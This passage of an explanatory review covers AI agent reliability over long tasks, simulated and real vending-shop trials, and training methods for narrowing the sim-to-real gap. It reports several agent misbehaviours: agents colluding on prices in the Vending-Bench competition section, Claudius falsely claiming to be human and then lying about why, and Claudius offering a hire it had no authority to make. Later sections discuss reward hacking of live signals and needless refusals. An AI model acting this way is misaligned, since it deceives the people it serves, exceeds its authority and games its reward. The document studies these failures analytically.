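A falling risk explains only part of the discrepancy. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k close to the human value, which would have explained the rest, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suggested that the data for any single model may be too noisy. He also pointed out that the Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, but their 99 per cent horizons differ by a factor of 20 in Hamilton's analysis. Much useful work requires 99 per cent reliability, and nobody knows how long a task current agents can do at that level.

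### A different explanation for the 27 minutes

The risk of failure may not fall during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can arise even if the risk stays constant during each task, as long as some tasks are riskier than others.

Opus 4.5's results are easy to reproduce this way. Suppose its half-life is 21 minutes on 30 per cent of tasks, perhaps because they involve a tool it uses badly, and nearly ten hours on the other 70 per cent. It would then succeed on 80 per cent of 27-minute tasks and 50 per cent of 289-minute ones, which matches METR's curve. The overall success rate falls quickly at first, because the agent fails most of the difficult tasks early, and then more slowly. Judged by the average alone, the agent would seem to become more reliable as it worked, even though its failure rate on each kind of task stayed constant.

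This explanation fits the evidence that agents always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others. It would also make the 80 per cent horizon less useful as a guide to safe use. If a developer gave this imaginary agent only short tasks, it would still often fail at the difficult kind, so it would be more useful to find out what those tasks have in common.

Errors in the human times could also widen the gap between the two horizons. If METR's contractors took unusually long over an easy task, or an expert underestimated how long a hard one would take, the relation between task length and success looks weaker than it is, and the fitted curve becomes flatter.

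Zhao shows that repeated runs can help distinguish these explanations. If each task has a constant risk, four attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a four-hour task of the same kind. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be four times shorter than the horizon for one success, however much the risk differs between tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. A risk that rises during a task would produce this result, because an agent would then be more likely to fail in one four-hour attempt than to fail at least once in four one-hour attempts.

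In Zhao's own analysis, all five leading models in METR's original data showed signs of a rising risk of failure as they worked. But the finding was weaker in METR's newer data, and it disappeared for tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people. It also depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm. One is that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If long tasks are harder from the start, the agent may not become less reliable as it works. To settle the question, researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths.

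### Decline within a single run

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, investigated why models that can solve hard problems fail at simple tasks when the tasks are made longer. They gave models all the knowledge and the complete plan needed for a long task, so that the models only had to carry it out.

A small improvement on each step makes a large difference over many steps. If a model completes each step correctly with probability q, it has a 50 per cent chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln q steps without a mistake. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent would add only 0.9 percentage points to its score on a single-step benchmark, but would increase this number from 69 steps to 693.

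But accuracy fell as tasks went on. Models were more likely to make mistakes when the record of their work already contained some, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The length of the record did not fully explain the decline, and larger models had the same weakness. Letting models reason before answering reduced self-conditioning and let them carry out much longer tasks.

Self-conditioning would make the support agent more likely to get its next lookup wrong after one wrong order number. This resembles the drift that imitation learning theory predicts, but here earlier mistakes make later ones more likely even though the model has been given the correct plan. OpenAI found a related weakness in its long-running model, which became worse at retaining instructions during long attempts.

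Self-conditioning and Ord's falling risk could both be real. Ord and Hamilton compared tasks of different lengths, while Sinha and colleagues followed models through the same task. If tasks vary as much as METR's data suggest, an agent can become less reliable during each attempt even though its average results across tasks make it seem to become more reliable.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a rising risk, but its results are harder to interpret. It gives a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects a success rate of 42 per cent after 8 steps, 33 per cent after 20 and 24 per cent after 100. These projections can't come from a 61 per cent chance of success at every step, which would give a success rate below 2 per cent after 8 steps. They may be averages over models with very different reliability, in which case they do not describe any one agent. The study also reports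 that agents choosing their own steps could collapse within as few as 16 steps. Still, it is right to advise developers to measure reliability on their own tasks instead of relying on published benchmarks.

### Cleaner than real work

METR's tasks are themselves synthetic environments. Each is self-contained, has clear instructions and can be reset, and most use a program to check whether the agent succeeded. A long time horizon is therefore evidence at the level of an independent simulated benchmark.

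METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work, and its research suggests that this matters. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, especially when the environment gave no clear feedback or they had to seek out relevant information themselves. In later work, agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. According to the article that reports the Opus 4.6 figure, human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, because the code was poor or didn't follow the project's conventions.

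The human times also come from people who were new to the task. An employee who knows the project would often be faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a day of that employee's work. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, although it found similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined. The messier tests therefore give more reason to doubt the length of the horizon than its growth.

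### A simulated shop

A few projects have tested agents on both a simulated business and a real one. *Vending-Bench* (2025), from the AI safety company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending machine. Each task, such as ordering stock or setting a price, is simple, so the test mainly measures whether the agent can keep making sensible decisions over time. Performance often deteriorated over long runs.

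In the newer Vending-Bench 2, as described by Epoch AI, the agent runs its business for a simulated year. This version draws on experience with real deployments and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The record of the agent's work can reach many millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year.

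In another version, several agents run competing machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, which isn't comparable with the $63,000 estimate for a machine without rivals.

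An agent can finish with a high balance without being reliable. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Scoring by balance may even reward bad conduct, because the instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. In Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Opus 4.8 scored much lower than Opus 4.7 but behaved better than other recent Claude models, so a shop owner might well prefer it despite the lower score.

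### A real shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff.

Claude lost money. Employees persuaded it to sell them goods, especially tungsten cubes, for much less than they had cost. At one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes*, it dropped this claim when it realised it was April Fool's Day, then falsely told employees that someone had instructed it to pretend as a joke.

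Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent now had a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making the agent follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times before it answered a request.

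Anthropic had less success when it appointed a second agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Seymour approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes talked all night about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, and Anthropic concludes that they shared many blind spots. Developers who use one agent to check another may face the same problem.

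Customers continued to find new weaknesses:

- An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a US law of 1958 bans trading in onion futures.
- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee who had reported it as a security guard, for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum.
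- During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius believed this, and eventually announced that a member of staff named Mihir had become the actual chief executive.

Reporters at the Wall Street Journal also tested the system and were harder on it. Futurism reports that their agent started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

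### What the simulation anticipated

| Problem | In the simulated business | In the real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent behaviour over a long run | Performance deteriorated in the first version | The claim to be human; conversations that lasted all night |
| Unreliable suppliers and refund demands | Added in the second version, after real deployments | Part of the experience on which the second version drew |
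| Price-fixing between competitors | Appeared when agents ran rival machines | Not tested, since the shop had no AI-run rival |
| Customers who press for bargains | Not among the published findings above | Tungsten cubes sold at a loss |
| False claims about votes or authority | Not among the published findings above | The mistaken announcement of a new chief executive |
| Unusual legal questions | Not among the published findings above | Onion futures; a wage below the minimum |

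The simulation gave early warning that agents lose coherence over long periods, and it revealed price-fixing that the office shop could not have shown. The problems that first appeared with real customers mostly arose because somebody lied to the agent, pressed it for a favour or suggested something unusual. Andon Labs could now add each of these to a simulator, as it did with refund demands, but it could not have tested for the onion contract beforehand unless someone had imagined it.

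Anthropic's staff were also unusual customers, as many were deliberately looking for weaknesses. Some of the improvement in the second phase came after they had grown tired of asking for discounts. An ordinary shop would probably face fewer attempts to exploit the agent, but the people making them would have more to gain.

Neither the simulation nor the shop measures the sim-to-real gap. Measuring it would require running both businesses with the same model, tools and instructions, and scoring them the same way. Futurism contrasts the Wall Street Journal's failed kiosk with Claude Opus 4.6's strong results in Vending-Bench 2, but an older model ran the kiosk, so the difference may be due to the newer model as well as the simulation.

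The shop is also weak evidence about synthetic training, because Anthropic did not train Claudius as a shopkeeper in any environment. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training its models to be helpful, which led the agent to treat customers as a kind friend would rather than as a business would. If that is right, practice in a simulated shop would help only if the simulated customers gave the agent a reason to refuse them.

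## Which changes to training narrow the gap, and by how much?

Developers can perturb an agent's training examples, choose more demanding environments, repair faulty tasks, or train the agent on real use. The first three have all raised scores under unfamiliar conditions, mostly with little visible loss of normal performance, but only in simulations. Training on real use addresses the gap most directly, though it creates problems that don't arise in a simulator.

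### Disturbed tool calls

Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy, ToolRL-DR, alongside AgentRobustBench, the test in which agents lost about 30 points when tool calls failed. ToolRL-DR applies domain randomisation to ToolRL, an existing method that trains a model by reinforcement learning on 4,000 synthetic tool calls and rewards it for choosing the right tool and input values. They kept ToolRL's training program but disturbed its examples in three of the four ways used in the benchmark: altered text, extra tools and misleading tool descriptions.

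The training left out runtime errors such as timeouts, because these occur only in response to a call, and ToolRL's examples are fixed texts with no live tool to call. Any improvement in handling failed calls therefore had to come from training on other kinds of disturbance.

The table shows the accuracy of four versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model.

| Training | Undisturbed tasks (%) | Extra tools (%) | Misleading descriptions (%) | Failed calls (%) |
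|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool training | 60.8 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| ToolRL | 63.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| ToolRL-DR, all examples disturbed | 64.3 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| ToolRL-DR, half disturbed | 65.8 | 50.6 | 29.4 | 42.6 |

Failed calls lowered the accuracy of the model trained with ToolRL by 31.5 points. After ToolRL-DR training with every example disturbed, the drop was 23.1 points, about 27 per cent smaller. The model with no tool training lost 23.7 points, so ordinary ToolRL had made the model more sensitive to failed calls, and ToolRL-DR mainly undid that harm. After a failed call, the ToolRL-DR model was about four points more accurate than the model with no tool training.

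Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to persistence. After a failed call, the ToolRL model made no further call in 380 cases, compared with about 240 for the ToolRL-DR model. Wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, so some of the extra attempts failed too. Because even a careless retry earns credit on the test, a shop's support agent trained this way might recover from more timeouts but also pay more customers twice.

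Accuracy on misleading descriptions improved more, by 12 points, but the model had trained on the same kinds of alteration. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model only on altered text and extra tools, its accuracy on misleading descriptions rose from 18.8 to 23.0 per cent. Accuracy reached 30.3 per cent when a training set of the same size included misleading descriptions. General robustness therefore accounts for only a little over a third of the rise to 30.3. The rest may come partly from shortcuts. In several of the alterations, the wrong tool always had an added ending such as "Budget" or "Fast", so a model could learn to avoid such names without reading the descriptions.

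Practice did not change how well the model handled extra tools. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a 3-billion-parameter model is too small to distinguish tools that share a name, but they did not train a larger one.

ToolRL-DR did not measurably reduce normal performance. But the margin of error on each undisturbed score is 6.5 points, so the test could have missed a loss of a few points. The method needs no more training examples than ToolRL, only a language model and some simple rules to alter them. Keeping half the examples undisturbed worked about as well as disturbing them all, so a developer who worries about normal performance can leave half of them undisturbed.

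### Altered examples for imitation

Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning applies a similar idea to agents that learn by imitation. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* proposes it after finding that agents trained on flawless examples ignored error messages, chose tools by familiar names and almost never refused an impossible task. It replaces 30 per cent of the examples with altered ones of three kinds:

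- **Unexpected feedback.** A successful trajectory contains an action a and its result o. The altered version is a, o′, a′, o, where o′ is a message that a tool or value has changed and a′ is the corrected action. For the support agent, o′ might be a notice that refunds now go through a different tool.
- **Impossible tasks.** A necessary tool returns a fatal error, no other tool can replace it, and the example ends with a refusal.
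- **Renamed tools.** A second model rewrites the tools' names and documentation without changing what the tools do.

The researchers tested the method on the artificial map service, again with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three columns below show the percentage change in accuracy relative to undisturbed tasks, so a fall from 80 to 40 per cent counts as −50. The last column shows the share of impossible tasks that the model refused.

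| Training | Familiar name, new meaning | Message naming a new tool | Reversed order of tools (see below) | Correct refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary examples, 200 steps | −67.7 | −48.2 | −39.9 | 0.3 |
| With all three alterations, 200 steps | +28.6 | +26.5 | +22.7 | 99.3 |
| Ordinary examples, 800 steps | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| With all three alterations, 800 steps | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |
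| Unexpected feedback only, 800 steps | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Impossible tasks only, 800 steps | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Renamed tools only, 800 steps | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |

After 800 steps, the three alterations together removed most of the loss in each column. The model also went from almost never refusing to nearly always refusing when it should. The gains at 200 steps look odd, because disturbed tasks should not be easier. The baseline is probably the ordinary model's score, which was still only about 66 per cent at that stage. If so, the model trained on altered examples solved about 84 per cent of the tasks with misleading names at 200 steps and about 79 per cent at 800.

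The third column is probably mislabelled. The researchers say it shows the test in which they reversed the order of the tools, but its figures for ordinary training match their results for the medical registration system, which kept the original order. In the reversed-order test, 800 steps of ordinary training lowered the model's accuracy from 82 per cent to about 40. It is therefore unclear whether altered examples help models handle a reversed tool order, a problem that neither imitation nor reinforcement learning had solved.

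Each kind of altered example mostly repaired its own kind of failure. Practice with unexpected feedback taught the model to switch tools but not to refuse, and practice with refusals barely helped it to switch. Practice with renamed tools helped more widely, in both the first and third columns. A developer who uses this method has to know roughly what will go wrong. The researchers generated the alterations without using the exact variations in the test, but both the training and the test included messages about changed tools and fatal errors. The results therefore don't show how the model would handle a kind of failure nobody had anticipated.

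The results table does not show whether the method makes the model worse in normal use. It omits the altered model's accuracy on undisturbed tasks and how often the model refuses tasks it could have completed. An agent that refused everything would score 100 per cent in the last column. This one did not, since it still answered most of the disturbed but solvable tasks, but even a small rate of needless refusals could matter to a shop, because most of its requests are solvable. If the support agent wrongly refused 2 per cent of 1,000 daily requests, about 20 customers a day would have to ask again or wait for a person.

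The proportion of altered examples also matters. At 20 per cent, the model refused 90.4 per cent of impossible tasks and lost more accuracy in all three other columns. At 40 per cent, it did slightly worse than at 30 per cent, perhaps because the altered examples began to displace ordinary ones.

Two other studies support parts of this approach. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) made minimal changes to the interfaces of existing benchmarks and found that imitation makes agents depend on the interface they trained with, to a degree that varies with the environment's complexity. This suggests that the reliance on familiar names is not limited to one map service. *Trajectory2Task* (2026) varied what users want instead of how tools behave. It generated tasks with more complicated requests, fine-tuned small models on successful attempts, and reports better results on kinds of tool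 the models had not trained with.

### Environments with more to read and more to plan

Altered examples prepare an agent for particular disturbances. A developer who doesn't know what work the agent will eventually do may also want to know which environments to train it in. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues investigated this at Meta by training an agent in one environment and testing it in others.

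The researchers used four simulations: the online store WebShop, the household ALFWorld, the science laboratory SciWorld, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, almost never succeeded in SciWorld at first, so they fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts in WebShop and ALFWorld. They then applied 150 steps of reinforcement learning in one environment and averaged the results of the last four saved versions. They repeated each experiment three times.

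| Environment used for training | Average text per state (characters) | Average attempt (steps) | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Sokoban (%) | SciWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | Used in training |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 20.0 | 34.0 | Used in training | 13.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 17.0 | Used in training | 9.0 | 13.8 |
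| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | Used in training | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

All 12 scores in unfamiliar environments fell. Training in SciWorld lowered them least, by an average of 2.2 points, and training in ALFWorld lowered them most, by 6.7. In this experiment, an environment that "generalises well" makes the agent forget less but doesn't make it better at other work.

Liu, Guan and their team explain the ranking by how much information each state contains and how much planning a task requires. They approximate information by the number of characters in the state, and planning by the average length of an attempt, counting every failure as the maximum of 50 steps. SciWorld and Sokoban have a lot of both. WebShop has long product pages but needs little planning, and ALFWorld has short descriptions.

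Realism mattered less. Training on Sokoban, which has nothing to do with laboratories, preserved more of the agent's ability in SciWorld than training in ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld's tasks resemble SciWorld's. This is some evidence against Surge AI's argument for its realistic support desk, though none of these four environments is as detailed as the support desk.

The evidence for the two properties is thin. Four environments are too few to separate their effects from those of the other differences between, say, a puzzle and a shop. On the planning measure, ALFWorld counts as "medium" with 42.0 steps and SciWorld as "high" with 43.5, a difference of only 1.5 steps. The researchers call this part of their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

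The researchers ruled out the simple explanation that the model forgot less after SciWorld training than after ALFWorld training because it had learned less. Its score had improved by only 20.2 points within SciWorld, compared with 60.6 within ALFWorld. But when they trained longer in Sokoban, until the improvement there reached 68 points, the model still preserved other skills better than after training in ALFWorld or WebShop. The longer training did cause some extra forgetting.

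### Adding irrelevant details

A better test of cause changes only one property. In half of the training attempts, the researchers added irrelevant text to what the agent read but kept the tasks, actions and rewards the same. In ALFWorld, for example, they might mention that a wall was blue or that a monitor in the room showed a shopping page.

They ran this experiment on two models, the fine-tuned one described above and one that had only had a little reinforcement learning in WebShop. The extra text raised 11 of 15 scores in unfamiliar environments, lowered three and left one unchanged. The combined success rate in those environments rose by 6 to 33 per cent, depending on the starting model and the training environment. The average gain was about one to five percentage points. The paper reports relative increases of up to 42.5 per cent, but some of its percentages are larger than its own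 success rates imply.

Adding irrelevant text changed the improvement within the training environment by no more than four points in either direction. Too much of it makes the task hard to learn, so the researchers recommend increasing the amount until performance in the training environment begins to fall.

The extra text reduced the drop in scores, but 14 of the 15 were still lower than before reinforcement learning. The researchers regard the result as proof that richer states cause better generalisation, but it could show only that agents benefit from practice at ignoring distractions. A developer can use the method either way, though the second explanation gives less reason to pay for environments rich in relevant detail.

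### What happens before and during reinforcement learning

Earlier fine-tuning, which included examples from WebShop, also reduced forgetting. After training in Sokoban, the model without this fine-tuning saw its WebShop success rate fall from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent, while the fine-tuned model's rate fell only from 38.3 to 34.0 per cent. The WebShop examples were the model's own unfiltered attempts, so this protection did not depend on expert demonstrations.

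Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on Sokoban, which was missing from the fine-tuning data. After training in WebShop, the fine-tuned model's Sokoban score fell from 14.1 to 9.0 per cent, while the other model's stayed at about 12.5. Fine-tuning seems to protect the skills it covers but make others easier to lose in later training. A developer who doesn't know what work an agent will do should therefore fine-tune it on a broad range of tasks.

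Liu and colleagues also recommend letting the model reason step by step during reinforcement learning. This did not always improve its score in the training environment, but they found it important for preserving skills elsewhere.

### Repairing the environments

None of these methods would correct a task that rewards the wrong behaviour. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* checked whether agents could complete the tasks on artificial websites. Agents trained in the verified environments scored higher than agents trained in unchecked ones by 6.2 points on tasks compatible with WebArena, 14.2 on WebShop and 16.5 on MiniWoB++, a collection of short exercises on simple web pages.

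These gains are larger than those from irrelevant text, though the models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison. They are also plausible, because an agent can learn only to cheat or guess from an impossible task. Anthropic's audit flagged over 10 per cent of the company's production environments, which suggests that even a large developer has many to repair.

All three tests are simulations, and the gain was smallest on the tasks modelled on full websites. Verification can establish that a button works and that the reward matches the task, but a simulated shop where payments never fail could pass every check and still leave the agent unprepared for failed payments. Developers need tasks that are both sound and varied. A check that rejects anything irregular could remove useful variety, because an automatic checker may not distinguish a deliberate timeout from a broken page.

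### Learning from live use

Real use provides variety that simulator builders struggle to imagine. Developers can bring it into training directly or indirectly. DeepSeek does so indirectly, by taking situations where its model failed while staff and partners were using it and rebuilding them as synthetic environments, where the model can fail repeatedly without harming anyone. The company doesn't separate the effect of these real sessions from that of its other data improvements.

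The direct way to narrow the gap is to reward the agent based on how real users respond, as the coding-tool company Cursor does. A coding tool can observe whether a programmer keeps an edit, reverses it or complains, so no simulator has to predict these reactions. But a live service lacks most of the advantages of simulation.

Training on real customer sessions gives up the ability to repeat a task. Group relative policy optimisation compares several attempts at the same task, but a customer with a cracked kettle makes only one request. A developer could instead compare the reward with an average over many customers, but the agent would then get too much credit for easy cases and too little for hard ones. Another difficulty, which Liu and colleagues point out, is that most recorded sessions come from an earlier version of the model than the one in training.

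Training on live use also exposes real people to the agent's mistakes. If developers drop tasks once a model passes them about 70 per cent of the time, the agent fails the remaining tasks at least three times in ten. This is harmless in a simulator, but a shop with 1,000 such requests a day would have at least 300 dissatisfied customers, some of them missing money. A business can realistically train on live use only where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, as when a programmer rejects a suggested edit. The agent therefore gets little practice with payments and deletions, where mistakes do the most harm.

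Live signals are also open to reward hacking. If the support agent is rewarded for good ratings, it can raise its score by giving refunds to customers who aren't entitled to them. If it is rewarded when customers don't write again, it can raise its score by making them give up. In Anthropic's office shop, staff talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. They were presumably pleased with the price, which shows how easily an agent can please customers by being generous without providing good service.

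Privacy limits what developers can collect. Support conversations contain names, addresses and payment details, and coding sessions may contain a company's unpublished software. DeepSeek avoided part of this problem by using volunteered data, but its staff and partners may not use the model as the public does. Removing personal details from a record can also remove the cause of a failure, such as a surname the agent misspelt in a tool call.

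### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Measured effect | Effect on normal performance | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL-DR | Loss from failed calls: 31.5 → 23.1 points | No measurable change, within a wide margin | Altered tasks from five simulated benchmarks |
| Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning | Correct refusals: 0.2 → 99.6%; loss from misleading names: 50.4 → 4.1% | Not in its results table | The artificial service used for training |
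| Irrelevant text in each state | Success in unfamiliar environments: up by 6 to 33% | Between −4 and +4 points | Other simulated environments |
| Verified websites | 6.2 to 16.5 points over unchecked ones | Not a separate measure | Three simulated benchmarks |

The largest improvement was in refusals, but it has the weakest evidence because training and testing used the same artificial service. Adding irrelevant text had a smaller effect, but researchers tested it more rigorously, in environments the agent had not trained in. Both forms of disturbance take little enough work to try on almost any agent. Verification takes more work, but developers need it anyway to trust the reward.

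The remedies address different failures, so a developer could combine them, but their benefits may not add up and the remedies can conflict. For example, ToolRL-DR makes an agent more persistent after an error, while refusal examples teach it when to stop. An agent needs to do both, so it has to tell temporary errors from permanent ones. No experiment here trained a single agent with both methods to test whether it could make that distinction.

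Evidence from live services still comes from experiments such as Microsoft's, in which training on copies of four websites raised success on the originals by ten points, but on tasks that researchers had written. None of these studies followed an agent in production for months to see whether it failed less often. Over such a period, a shop changes its tools and returns policy, and customers find new ways to exploit the agent, so a benefit measured just after training could fade. The most serious failures might also be too rare to appear in tests as small as the 199 original tasks in ToolRL-DR's benchmark.
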